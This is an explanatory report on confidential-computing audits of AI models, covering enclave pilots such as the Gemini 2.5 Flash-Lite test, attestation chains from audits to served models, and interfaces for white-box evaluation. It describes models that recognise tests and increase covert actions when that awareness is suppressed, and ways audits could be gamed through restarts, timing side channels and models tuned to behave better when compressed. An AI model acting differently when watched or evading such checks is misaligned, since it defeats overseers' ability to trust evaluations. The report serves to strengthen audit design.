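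To test the procedure, the participants ran GPT-2 on only five rows of a biology dataset called CAMEL-bio. That is too few to usefully measure a model's knowledge of biology.

Writing the evaluation, approving it and getting the result took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, with everyone on the same call. Transferring the material, running the model and delivering the result took 1 minute and 11 seconds, about 4% of the total. The participants spent nearly all the rest reaching agreement. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues concluded that future research should look for ways to avoid this negotiation.

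The trial took only half an hour, but the participants were using public material, a tiny test and a simple task. If the material were secret, both organisations' lawyers and security staff would need to approve the arrangement. The researcher who wrote the evaluation could also see the model's full architecture. This did no harm because GPT-2's architecture is public, but a developer would want to hide its own model's architecture.

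The participants also found the technical detail hard to absorb. They asked for something like the lock icon in a web browser, which shows that a connection is secure without users having to read its certificates. Such an icon would make evaluations quicker, but users would have to trust whoever decides when it appears.

### The 2026 pilots

In the summer of 2026, two auditors used PySyft to test Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a proprietary Google model, in an enclave that held real secrets. One was AVERI, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for outside audits of the most advanced models. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, launched it that January (Fortune, 2026). The other was Singapore's AI Safety Institute, which used its own private prompts to check whether the model would produce content that is harmful in Singapore's context.

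AVERI took its prompts from a reserve set of AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry body MLCommons. No model had ever processed these prompts. Their writers had signed strict non-disclosure agreements, and most members of the MLCommons working groups had not seen the prompts. The selection covered weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime.

Google sent the uncompressed weights into an enclave with an Intel processor and one H100 GPU. Inside the enclave, Google's model server communicated over a connection that can only link programs on the same machine. AVERI encrypted the prompts before they went in, decrypted the answers that came out, and had its staff grade them.

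AVERI therefore did not need to run secret scoring code next to Google's weights. This made the pilot easier than the general case that Trask and colleagues describe, in which both parties bring confidential code. AVERI had roughly the same access as it would through an API, except that Google was not supposed to see the prompts or the answers.

Nobody outside the project knows how well the model did. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), AVERI gave Google a confidential report with written findings and some small-scale measurements, and the partners published only the method. Trask and colleagues also do not say how many prompts either auditor used. The published result is that two pairs of organisations agreed on the arrangement and completed a run.

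That is still an advance on the 2024 trial. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* acknowledges that the earlier trial missed its main goal of having two organisations protect their actual confidential material. Trask and colleagues mention that MedPerf, an MLCommons platform, had already tested encrypted medical-imaging models in the same Google Cloud environment. The 2026 test was new in using a proprietary language model and another organisation's closed safety test.

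### What the auditors had to take on trust

In the Gemini pilot, some of Google's proprietary code ran in the enclave without inspection or an allow-list, which AVERI knew and accepted. To use the allow-list fully, Google would have had to run the model with functions from open-source libraries only, and the team decided that this was too much engineering for the project.

Google's staff could not read the prompts in the normal course of the test, because the prompts arrived encrypted and the enclave encrypted its memory. But AVERI could not fully rule out that the uninspected code would pass something on. It had to rely on the surrounding software to block any outgoing connection, and on Google's good faith. The statement in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts" is therefore stronger than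 the evidence supports.

The enclave makes it much less likely that the auditor's questions slip into training data by accident, but it offers less protection from a developer that deliberately writes code to steal them. Isaac and colleagues suggest using the method for cybersecurity evaluations and tests by government bodies, whose questions would be the most tempting to steal.

Google also took less risk than the description suggests, because the weights stayed in its own cloud. The pilot therefore does not show whether a developer would send its weights to an enclave on a competitor's or an auditor's machine.

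Nobody outside the partnership has tested the security of the pilots. The technical report has thirty authors, from Google, OpenMined, AVERI, MLCommons and the Singapore institute, all of which took part. It describes no attempt to extract the prompts or the weights. A failed attack by an independent team would be much better evidence of security than a run in which everyone cooperated.

AVERI had no direct financial reason to please Google. MINT Research quotes Brundage as saying that AVERI took no compensation for the work. Its policy is to refuse cash from the companies that build the most advanced models, but it accepts free API use from several of them, including Google DeepMind.

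The name "double-blind" is also debatable. In a double-blind drug trial, neither the patients nor the doctors know who is getting the drug, so their expectations cannot influence the results. AVERI's graders knew that they were reading answers from a Google model, and Google knew who was testing it. The pilots kept each party's material secret from the other but did not control for the graders' expectations. Trask and colleagues also use the phrase "mutual secrecy", which is more accurate. An auditor could blind the graders by mixing answers from several models and hiding which model wrote each one.

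### How far was the tested model from the frontier?

Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite was a small, cheap model and already more than a year old when the auditors tested it, though Trask and colleagues call it "frontier-class". Epoch AI's *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite (Jun 2025)* dates the preview version to 17 June 2025. According to Google's technical report, *Gemini 2.5*, the company made the smaller models in the series by distillation, or training a small model to imitate a larger one.

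The benchmark results show how quickly such models age. The table in The Decoder's *Google's fastest and cheapest model Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite got smarter* compares the tested model with the one that replaced it in early 2026:

| Measure | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (difficult science questions) | 66.7% | 86.9% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (very hard academic questions) | 6.9% | 16.0% |
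| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 34.3% | 72.0% |
| Price per million output tokens | $0.40 | $1.50 |

The newer model is also a budget model, so the distance to Google's best system was larger than these figures show.

For a test of secrecy, a weak model can be almost as useful as a strong one, because the enclave encrypts both in the same way. The model's size matters more than its ability. Trask and colleagues do not give the number of parameters, but if all the weights fitted into the GPU's 80 gigabytes of memory, the model had at most 80 billion parameters at one byte each, or 40 billion at two bytes each. It could have been much smaller. A model with a trillion parameters would be at least 12 times as large, and Trask and colleagues write that frontier models are growing beyond trillions.

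Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues warned after the 2024 trial that, when a model is spread over many GPUs, the timing of the traffic between them could reveal proprietary information about it. The pilots could not test for this because they ran on a single GPU. OpenMined was also working on hiding the model's architecture in 2024, and the 2026 report still lists this among the next steps.

The value of the secrets matters too. Google could accept the risk of trying a new procedure on an ageing budget model, but its security staff might set stricter conditions for an unreleased flagship or a version without safeguards.

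### Who can switch the enclave off?

According to Trask and colleagues, the party that starts the enclave gets only one privilege, the ability to turn it off. This gives it no access to the weights or the questions. But a developer that hosts the test could try to stop a run that is going badly, blame a technical fault, and ask to start again.

To do this on purpose, the developer needs some idea of the score. In the AVERI pilot only AVERI could decrypt the answers, but a host can still see how long a run takes. In a safety test, this may be informative, because a refusal is usually short and a harmful answer is often long. The Decoder lists the tested model's normal speed as 366 tokens per second. Imagine 1,000 prompts that the model answers one after another, with 50 tokens for a refusal and 500 for a harmful answer:

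- If the model refuses every time, it writes 50,000 tokens in about 2 minutes and 17 seconds.
- If it gives 200 harmful answers, it writes 140,000 tokens in about 6 minutes and 23 seconds.

A host could tell these runs apart by timing them, without seeing their contents. It could stop the bad run after three minutes, before the auditor had the full result. The auditor can prevent this by padding every answer to the same length and having the software release nothing before a fixed time. The host might still learn something from the machine's power use.

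Restarting the same model on the same test would usually gain the developer little. Suppose the model gives a harmful answer to a share *p* of *n* prompts, and chance affects each answer independently. The standard deviation of the measured share is then at most

√(p(1 − p) / n)

With a failure rate of *p* = 10% and *n* = 1,000 prompts, the standard deviation of the measured rate is 0.95 percentage points. The best of five runs would be about 1.16 standard deviations better than average, so the developer could lower its reported failure rate from 10% to about 8.9% by choosing that run. Smaller tests are more vulnerable to this kind of selection. With 100 prompts, the developer could lower the reported rate to about 6.5%.

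The developer could gain much more by changing the model between runs. It could stop the test, load a version with stronger safeguards, and try again. Meta did something similar when it tested 27 private variants on Chatbot Arena, although Meta could also see the scores.

The auditor would notice a restart, because after a shutdown it has to check the new enclave, send its questions again and approve the code again. A developer cannot secretly repeat a test when the auditor holds the only copy of the questions. The run-once rule might not prevent repeats, however, because an enclave that deletes everything at shutdown also deletes its record of earlier runs. The parties would have to keep the count outside the enclave.

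Outsiders cannot see whether a test was restarted, so a customer or regulator who reads a good score cannot tell whether it came from the first run or the fifth. Participants in the 2024 trial shared a log of every action in the project, but outsiders did not see it. For the 2026 pilots, Trask and colleagues describe no log of starts and no rule for runs that end early.

A transparency log, a public record that allows additions but no deletions, could fill this gap. Before loading the questions, the enclave's software would send the log an attestation and hashes of the weights and the test. It would continue only after receiving a signed receipt, and it would add a second entry when the run finished. If the host blocked the connection to the log, the test would not begin. If the host switched off the enclave mid-run, the log would contain a start entry with no matching end entry. If the developer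 then changed the weights, the next start entry would contain a different hash.

Logging every start would make it harder for the host to hide that it had stopped a run, but would not prevent it from doing so. The log also would not show why a run stopped, since a power failure and a deliberate shutdown look the same in it. The parties could agree in advance to mention every unfinished run when they publish a score, and to allow only a few restarts. They could also have the enclave send out encrypted answers in equal-sized batches at fixed intervals, so that the auditor keeps the answers it has already received if the run stops.

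The developer can also hide a bad result in a simpler way, by making confidentiality a condition of the test. AVERI's findings on Gemini went to Google and not to the public, because the partners had set out to demonstrate a method. Such a test would appear in a log as a completed run with no published score. Outsiders could ask for the result, but they could not make the developer or the auditor release it.

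## How can anyone check that the audited model is the one in use?

Suppose an auditor has tested a model in an enclave and everyone accepts the score. The enclave then shuts down and deletes its copy of the weights. The developer's customers get their answers from other machines, and they can't tell from the score which weights those machines have loaded. Since the audit, the developer might have trained the model further, switched to a cheaper one, or loaded the wrong version by mistake.

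*Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), a proposal for auditing hosted models, points out that testers who attack a deployed model can find faults in it but cannot verify that it is the expected version. More testing does not solve this, because two versions can give the same answers to every question in a test and still differ on others.

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to connect the audit to the service. Its design uses enclaves to compress the model, audit it, and serve users. At each stage, the enclave signs a statement linking certain hashes. The statements about compression and the audit go into a transparency log, which lets a user trace an answer back to a test score.

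### Three linked attestations

All three stages begin with the usual attestation. Once the developer, auditor or user has checked it, they encrypt their material with the enclave's public key and send it to the enclave.

The first stage, preparation, is optional. Schnabl and colleagues include it because some enclaves have too little memory for the full model, M. The enclave decrypts M and quantises it, which means that it stores each parameter in fewer bits. It then hashes both the original and the compressed model, M_q, and signs the pair:

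A₁ = Sign(H(M), H(M_q))

The enclave returns the encrypted M_q to the developer and publishes A₁. Anyone can then verify, without seeing either file, that approved software made the second from the first.

For the audit, the developer sends M_q, and the auditor sends its code and questions. The enclave runs the auditor's code against the model in a sandbox, a closed-off area that keeps this code from altering the rest of the software. The run produces a single overall result, R, and the enclave signs:

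A₂ = Sign(H(M_q), H(test), R)

Here "test" means the auditor's code and questions together. The score, R, becomes public, but the questions stay secret. Copying the paper's pseudocode would introduce a flaw, because the pseudocode signs only the two hashes and publishes R separately. Someone who controlled the publishing step could attach a different score to a genuine signature. The paper's main text describes the safe version, which includes R in the signed data.

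In the third stage, the enclave that serves users fetches A₁ and A₂ from the log and includes them in its own attestation, so a user can see the model's history before sending anything. The developer loads the model. The enclave's software hashes it and shuts down if the hash does not match that history. The user then sends an encrypted prompt, p, and gets back the answer, x, with a receipt:

A₃ = Sign(H(M), p, x, R)

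The user gets the receipt in encrypted form, because it contains the prompt and the answer. The user decides whether to show it to anyone else.

Without the log, the developer could show different genuine attestations to different audiences. If two audits of the same model produced different scores, it could show customers the better one and a regulator the worse one. A public log lets everyone find both. The log also lists the enclave software and its build scripts, so outsiders can rebuild the software. If researchers find a flaw in one version, users can reject the receipts that depended on that version.

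A user who looks up the test in the log finds only a hash and cannot tell from it whether the questions were good. In this design, the auditor and a regulator agree on the code and questions beforehand, and the user relies on the regulator's judgement.

### From an audit to a user's receipt

Suppose an enclave compresses a model whose hash begins with 7A1, producing one whose hash begins with C40. The AI Security Institute tests the compressed model with a secret set of questions, whose hash begins with E92, and finds harmful answers to 2.4% of them. The developer then serves the uncompressed model to the public.

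| Stage | What the enclave signs | Where it goes |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | 7A1 became C40 | Public log |
| Audit | C40, tested with E92, scored 2.4% | Public log |
| Use | 7A1 gave this answer to this question; the audit score is 2.4% | The user |

A user asks which painkillers are safe to take together. When the answer arrives, a program on the user's computer checks that the signature traces back to the chip's manufacturer, that the enclave was running approved software, and that the question and answer in the receipt match those on the screen. It then finds the log entry linking 7A1 to C40 and the one linking C40 to the score. The program needs an up-to-date list of approved software. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), which applies attestation to an AI system that assesses funding applications, notes that the strength of the evidence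 depends partly on how current this list is.

If the developer trains the model further and loads the new version, whose hash begins 5F8, the enclave shuts down because the log has no entry for that file. The developer could still answer users from an ordinary server, but without valid receipts. The scheme therefore protects only people who notice when a receipt is missing. Most people would leave that check to the app, and if the developer also wrote the app, they would need a checking program from someone else.

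If the advice about painkillers turns out to be dangerous, the user can give the regulator the receipt as evidence that the advice came from a model with a good score. Schnabl and colleagues suggest that the operator of a self-driving car could similarly prove in court, after an accident, that the audited model was driving.

### What did the prototype cost to run?

Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Nitro Enclaves, Amazon's version of the technology, which run on ordinary processors without a GPU. They used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta with 8 billion parameters, compressed to 4 bits each. They ran 500 prompts from each of three public tests: MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge; XSum, a test of writing short summaries; and ToxicChat, a test for offensive or harmful answers. For comparison, they ran the same compressed model on processors without an enclave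 and the uncompressed model on an NVIDIA L40S GPU.

| | Enclave, 4 cores | Processor, 4 cores | Processor, 8 cores | GPU, uncompressed model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 3.54 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $3.01 | $0.12 |
| MMLU accuracy | 51.4% | 52.6% | 48.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic answers | 2.4% | 2.0% | 1.7% | 2.6% |

The paper's introduction puts the cost at 2.2 times that of a processor and 21.7 times that of a GPU. The first figure is right, but the second compares the GPU with a processor that has no enclave. By the paper's own table, the enclave costs about 48 times as much as the GPU:

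5.80 / 0.12 ≈ 48

Encryption accounts for little of this gap. On the same number of cores, the enclave was only about 10% slower than the plain processor. It cost roughly twice as much because Schnabl and colleagues had to rent a machine twice the size. The rest of the gap comes from running a language model without a GPU. At 1.84 tokens per second, 500 answers of 100 tokens each would take more than seven and a half hours, compared with about four minutes on the GPU.

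They expected a version on protected GPUs to reduce the overhead to about five times. Khan, Asad and Grunseid have since measured much smaller losses on Blackwell GPUs. An uncompressed 8-billion-parameter model needs about 16 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so it fits easily on one H100 and no longer needs the preparation stage.

That was already possible in 2025, since the H100 supported confidential computing and Schnabl and colleagues chose Nitro as a lowest common denominator. The larger change since then is in how many GPUs one enclave can use. Schnabl and colleagues reported that protected GPUs could not yet work together. NVIDIA introduced a mode for eight H100 or H200 GPUs, but it left the fast NVLink connections between them unencrypted. The first general release for the B200 allowed only one GPU per protected virtual machine. With current Blackwell systems, an enclave can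 span eight GPUs with encrypted links.

Confidential computing is also being extended to whole racks. VentureBeat reports that NVIDIA's Vera Rubin NVL72, announced in January 2026, encrypts the connections between its 72 GPUs and 36 processors. The previous generation of racks may get something similar. Super Protocol (2026), a confidential computing vendor, says NVIDIA announced support for them on 21 October. On those racks, the tenant has to build and secure the machine's main operating system as well as everything that runs on it, so an auditor would have more software to review.

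One weakness of the prototype is that users have to trust Amazon both to make the Nitro hardware and to run the cloud. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on several makers' enclaves and letting each party choose which attestation to believe. This would make the score harder to forge but the weights and questions easier to steal, because a thief would need to break only one of the enclaves.

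### Can an audit of a compressed model stand for the full one?

The attestation from the preparation stage proves where the compressed file came from. Schnabl and colleagues hope it will also convince people that the audit is a valid approximation for the full model. That is a claim about behaviour, so it needs evidence from tests.

The results leave the question open. The full model on the GPU scored 7.5 percentage points higher on MMLU than the compressed model in the enclave. Some of that gap comes from answers in the wrong format. Excluding these raises the compressed model's accuracy to 57.4%. Chance also contributes, since the three processor runs of an identical model differed by up to four points.

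In an experiment outside the enclave, Schnabl and colleagues compared the model at 2, 4 and 8 bits per parameter. On MMLU, counting only readable answers, the 4-bit version scored 56.2% and the 8-bit version 57.5%. The three versions gave toxic answers to 10, 12 and 11 of 500 prompts. They conclude that compression may have little effect on toxicity. But 12 out of 500 is compatible with a true rate from about 1.4% to 4.1%, so one version could be more than twice as toxic as another without the test showing it. The experiment also left out the uncompressed model, the one users would get.

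If compression makes a model less capable, the compressed version will score lower than the full model on a test for knowledge of biological weapons. A low score on the compressed version would then be poor grounds for releasing the full model.

A dishonest developer that knew the compression method in advance could also try to train a model that behaves more carefully when compressed than at full precision. The auditor would test the compressed version, and every signature would still be valid.

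The simplest remedy is to serve the compressed model to users, which the protocol allows, so that the audit covers the exact file in use. Otherwise the auditor should test the full model in a larger enclave, or at least run part of the secret test on both versions and compare the answers one by one. Testing only a compressed version is good enough for a rough comparison on a public benchmark, but it is not enough for a release decision, which requires testing the model that users will get.

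### What a hash of the weights leaves out

Users rarely interact with a model alone, because commercial services surround it with other software. The developer can change much of that software without changing the model's weights.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes two of its products, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, as "sharing identical model weights". Fable is available to the public and blocks more requests about biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos is for vetted users. A receipt that contained only the hash of the weights could not distinguish the two.

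The system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer puts before every conversation, has a large effect of its own. Anthropic tested the Fable 5.1 weights once through the API without a system prompt and once with nearly the same prompt as its consumer website, claude.ai. Neither test included the safeguards that the company adds in production.

| Test | No system prompt | claude.ai prompt |
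|---|---|---|
| Harmless responses to single harmful requests | 94.67% | 99.53% |
| Appropriate handling of long conversations about suicide and self-harm | 60% | 94% |
| Appropriate handling of long conversations about child safety | 84% | 100% |

In the first test, the failure rate fell from 5.33% to 0.47%. Anthropic made these measurements itself, and those for long conversations about self-harm have wide margins of error. Even so, a customer could learn little from an auditor's score for these weights without knowing which system prompt the auditor had used.

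A service may also route some requests to a different model. When Anthropic released the earlier Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the service automatically passed some requests about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). An auditor who sent biology questions to the public service could therefore have been testing Opus 4.8. An accurate receipt would have to name the model that answered each question.

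Fable 5 also had a safeguard that secretly weakened answers when a filter detected work on building advanced AI models. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). After researchers protested, the company apologised and made the safeguard visible to users.

*Notes on Inference Integrity*, from the research organisation Forethought, quotes the three methods that Anthropic listed for weakening a model's answers. The service could rewrite the user's prompt, use steering vectors (numbers added to the model's activations while it runs), or apply parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which typically keeps a small set of extra weights separate from the main ones. All three can leave the main weights file and its hash unchanged.

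Forethought warns that a company could use the same methods to make a model less honest on one topic, or to treat one political group differently. The company could limit the change to very few people, and an auditor outside that group would not see it. Forethought wants developers to pledge not to make such undisclosed changes, and to publish "system specs" that describe how the whole service should behave.

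An enclave could turn part of that pledge into something a user can check. The measured software could hash every component it loads and combine the results:

H(system) = H(H(weights) ‖ H(system prompt) ‖ H(filters) ‖ H(tools) ‖ H(settings) ‖ H(routing rules))

The settings include those for sampling, which control how randomly the model chooses each word. The Fable 5 safeguard needed a filter and a way to alter the answers, so both would have affected the combined hash. But the auditor would have to read these components to find out what they did. The measured software must also reject any component that is not on the list.

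Some parts of a service have no fixed hash. A model that searches the web reads pages that change every day, so the software can record the search rules but can't fix the results in advance. Memory of earlier conversations causes a similar problem. Schnabl and colleagues avoid it by giving each user session a new enclave with empty memory, but many commercial assistants remember their users.

A hash can also change when the model has not, such as when a developer converts the weights to a different file format for another type of chip. In the preparation stage, an enclave can perform the conversion and sign both hashes to link them. Schnabl and colleagues suggest using this stage for fine-tuning as well. An attestation would then show which model the fine-tuned one came from, but the old score would not carry over, because fine-tuning is meant to change behaviour.

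### What should trigger a new audit?

If every new hash required a full audit, developers could hardly update anything. The rules have to depend on what changed and on what the audit measured. One possible set is as follows:

| Change | New hash for the weights? | Reasonable response |
|---|---|---|
| Same numbers in a new file format | Yes | Attest the conversion |
| Compression | Yes | Compare both versions on part of the test |
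| Further training | Yes | Repeat the audit |
| New system prompt | No | Repeat the tests of behaviour |
| Updated filter | No | Test the filter |
| New tool, such as the ability to run code | No | Repeat the tests of dangerous capabilities |
| Routing to another model | No | Audit that model and check the routing rule |

Filters are the hardest case because developers change them often, usually for good reasons. Anthropic told Goldman that it would keep refining its filters to respond to new threats. If each update invalidated the audit, the company would have a reason to delay fixing a weakness. An auditor can avoid this by reporting separate scores for the model without filters and for the filters. The model's score would then still be valid after a filter update.

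Repeating an automated test is cheap, since 500 answers of 100 tokens cost about six cents at the GPU price in the Cambridge prototype. But if the developer sees a score after every small change, it can gradually tune its system to the test without ever reading it. The auditor could limit this by reporting only pass or fail and replacing some questions each time.

Developers' own rules for new assessments have tended to be looser. Anthropic's *The Need for Transparency in Frontier AI* proposes that a developer update its system card if it has "substantially revised" the model, so someone must judge which revisions are substantial. In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of running its alignment assessments before publicly releasing any model "significantly more capable" than those in its last risk report. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) records that the company retired this goal in October,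 although it still publishes such assessments.

Capability gains alone are a poor trigger for new tests, because a new version can be less safe without being much more capable. Without a system prompt, Fable 5.1 responded harmlessly to 94.67% of harmful requests, compared with 96.94% for Fable 5. Anthropic tested the new version and published the decline. A hash in a public log would let outsiders see that the version had changed even if the developer decided no new test was necessary.

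### What have developers put into use?

In May 2026, the nonprofit FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety held a workshop on the assurance and verification of AI development (AViD) for more than 100 researchers and engineers. Participants gave considerable attention to proving which version of a model is running. According to the organisers' summary, *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), this appears technically feasible with current methods and commercially useful, because developers also want to know whether an intruder or an employee has tampered with a model.

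However, the summary describes current confidential computing as typically unsuitable for large-scale use of the largest models, whose weights take up several terabytes. An alternative that does not require an enclave is to repeat a sample of the model's computations elsewhere and compare the outputs.

Anthropic has publicly gone furthest toward this. In April 2026 it set a goal of building a prototype of "provable inference" by 30 September, which it described as a way of signing a model's outputs so that others could attribute them to a specific set of weights. The company was worried that attackers might break into its systems and modify a model after training.

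Anthropic reported success on 19 October. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026), the prototype runs on the systems that serve its models in production and checks that outputs come from a specific set of weights. The company also signs all its internal token traffic, which has caught one "extremely rare, benign integrity glitch". Anthropic now calls the work "inference verification" because it believes there are several ways to get high assurance and "provable inference" suggests too narrow an approach.

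The report is Anthropic's own and gives no technical details, error rates or results from simulated attacks. It also doesn't describe how a customer or an auditor could check the signatures. A system like this can protect Anthropic from an intruder who swaps the weights, but it could protect customers from a developer that swaps them only if the signing key were outside the developer's control, as it is in an enclave, or if outsiders had some other way to check the result.

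Commercial enclave services come closer to that, but most customers use them to keep data from the cloud operator. Schnabl and colleagues compare their design to Private Cloud Compute, which Apple uses to run some of its AI features, because both let outsiders inspect the software. Google Cloud's Confidential Space, which hosted the Gemini pilots, lets a customer check the hardware and software before sending any data. To offer receipts like those in the Cambridge design, such a service would also have to hash the model and its surrounding components, find the matching audit in a public log, and sign each answer. The developer would have to agree to all of this, including the log entries for audits that went badly.

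## Can an auditor look inside a model without being able to copy it?

Even when a user can trace an answer back to an audited model, the audit may have missed faults in that model. The auditors in the 2026 Gemini pilots judged the model only by its answers, which do not reveal every fault. To find the rest, an auditor has to examine what the model computes before it responds. The developer could allow this by handing over the weights, but the auditor could then copy the model. Engineers are looking for ways to measure a running model's internal computations while its weights stay in an enclave.

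### What answers alone can miss

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) argued that auditors need more than a model's outputs, and that deeper access helps with adversarial attacks, interpretability and fine-tuning. An adversarial attack searches for inputs that defeat a model's safeguards. An auditor with black-box access has to try one wording after another. White-box access lets the auditor guide the search with gradients, which show how a small change to each part of the input would change the output. Interpretability research tries to work out what a model's activations represent. Fine-tuning can bring back an ability that safety training has suppressed but not removed.

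*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit and leaves open when an auditor needs more. Black-box tests work on any kind of model and carry less risk than deeper access. The paper also claims that the test results are guaranteed to match how the system would behave in practice.

That claim is hard to maintain if a model can tell when it is being tested. According to IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*, OpenAI, Apollo Research and Anthropic have shown that the most advanced models can already do this very reliably. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes an experiment with OpenAI's o3, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. When researchers removed the passages in which o3 considered that it might be in a test, the model's rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%.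 When they inserted such passages, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%.

A model may also recognise a test without writing that it does. Anthropic looked for this in its model Mythos Preview. The written reasoning showed awareness of a test in 0.8% of cases, but an analysis of the activations found it in 6.5%. Part of the method used contrasting sets of prompts. In a simple version, researchers run some prompts that look like tests and some that look like real work, and record the activations, h, at one layer. The difference between the two averages gives a direction, v:

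v = mean(h for test-like prompts) − mean(h for realistic prompts)

If the activations for a new prompt point strongly along v, the model may be treating that prompt as a test. Researchers can also push the activations the other way while the model runs, a technique called steering:

h′ = h − αv

Here α sets the strength of the push. When Anthropic suppressed directions related to evaluation awareness in Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, some kinds of misaligned behaviour increased.

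These experiments require different levels of access. For the o3 experiment, an auditor only needs to read and edit the model's reasoning, which is grey-box access. The 6.5% figure requires access to activations, and the detection method behind it might respond to formal wording rather than to a suspicion of being tested. The steering results are stronger evidence because the model's behaviour changed. But any change to the activations can disturb a model, so an auditor should compare the effect with that of a random change of the same size. Apollo tests models for the leading developers and would benefit from the access it recommends, but the experiments show that an auditor who sees only answers can underestimate bad behaviour.

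Few outsiders can run such experiments on proprietary models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes grey-box and white-box access as highly limited and at the developer's discretion. Trask and colleagues write that the evaluators who get the weights tend to have close ties to the developer, for example as its employees. Apollo wants outside evaluators to get access equivalent to that of the developer's own testers, unless the developer can show that they don't need it. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) would reserve white-box access for certain cases, such as when a model's capabilities have jumped suddenly, when a test will decide whether a model is released, or when privacy-preserving tools can support the access.

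### An interface in place of the weights

*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, a paper from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, proposes such a tool. The model runs in an enclave, and an "Evaluation Instrumentation Interface" gives the auditor selected signals from inside the model but never the weights. An egress pipeline controls what leaves the enclave. The design is meant to find faults that black-box tests cannot reliably detect, such as suppressed abilities, hidden mechanisms, and dangerous knowledge that the developer tried and failed to remove.

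Pour Demain, a think tank in Brussels, has proposed a similar architecture. McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026), in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*, list the four kinds of access it offers:

| Access | What it involves | What an auditor could use it for |
|---|---|---|
| Activation capture | Recording the numbers that a chosen layer computes | Checking whether the model recognises a test |
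| Representation steering | Changing those numbers while the model runs | Checking whether it behaves worse when it does not recognise a test |
| Expert-routing analysis | Recording which of the model's sub-networks, or "experts", process each token | Looking for parts that respond only to one subject |
| Input gradients | Measuring how strongly each part of the input affects the output | Finding the words that trigger a behaviour |

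The auditor can use all four without taking the raw signals out of the enclave. Suppose the AI Security Institute asks a model biology questions and wants to know whether the model treats them as a test. Inside the enclave, the institute's code could compute the direction v, score each question, steer the model, and grade the new answers, and only the scores would have to leave.

Research is harder to control when the auditor doesn't know in advance what code it will need. An interpretability researcher writes new commands in response to earlier results, so the enclave's start-up measurements don't cover them. *INTCC* (2026), a general design for interactive work in enclaves, therefore splits the system in two. The researcher writes commands in one part, using stand-ins for the sensitive data. The data themselves stay in the other part, whose software the enclave has measured.

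The measured part labels data by sensitivity and keeps track of the labels as it computes. In an audit, the weights might have the label W and the questions the label Q. Activations depend on both:

label(activations) = label(weights) ⊔ label(questions) = {W, Q}

The symbol ⊔ means the result inherits both labels. Anything the researcher computes from the activations also inherits them, and it can leave only through a release function the parties have approved. For example, the function might average the scores of at least 100 questions and round the result. The labels restrict where results may go, unlike an allow-list for secret code, which restricts the functions the code may call. INTCC also produces a zero-knowledge proof that the researcher followed the rules, so an auditor could keep its method secret.

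*Sharing is caring* (2026) applies a related idea to a chain of several enclaves, so that only the points where data enter and leave would need to be trusted. Reviewers would then have much less code to read, but a mistake in a release function could undo the protection of the whole chain.

### What could each side do to the other?

*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* includes a formal threat model and an analysis of the remaining risks. An earlier paper on remote testing, *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (2025; "GPAI" means general-purpose AI), sorts the technical protections into five groups. Input privacy keeps the weights and questions secret during the test, and output privacy stops people from working them out from the results. Input verification checks that the right material went in, and output verification checks that the results are genuine.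 Flow governance covers who may decide what happens to the information. An enclave helps mainly with input privacy and verification, so output privacy depends on the rules for what may leave the enclave.

A dishonest auditor, or someone who has stolen an honest auditor's account, could hide pieces of the weights in the audit results. A dishonest developer could supply an interface that returns activations from a safer model, or one that records which directions the auditor is looking for. Both parties therefore need to review the interface and check its measurement, even if the developer wrote it.

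The ICML paper describes three deployment topologies, or ways of arranging the system, which distribute trust differently so that more developers will agree to take part. In any such arrangement, much depends on who hosts the machine:

| Host | Whom the developer has to trust | Whom the auditor has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | The chip manufacturers and whoever reviewed the release functions | The chip manufacturers, whose protection has to withstand a developer with physical access |
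| The auditor | The chip manufacturers, whose protection has to withstand an auditor with physical access | The chip manufacturers and whoever reviewed the interface |
| A commercial cloud | The cloud operator and the chip manufacturers not to collude | The same companies, provided that the cloud operator is independent of the developer |
| A neutral institution | The institution's staff and the chip manufacturers | The same |

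A developer would probably find the first arrangement easiest to accept, but it also gives the auditor the most reason to worry about side channels.

### The Tinfoil and Pour Demain trial

The ICML paper describes confidential computing as ready for production use, but the interface still needs to be built and tested. Pour Demain has tested part of its own design with Tinfoil, a company that sells an enclave platform. McCann-Sayles and Verma wrote their account of the trial for Tinfoil's website, so it comes from a vendor with an interest in the result.

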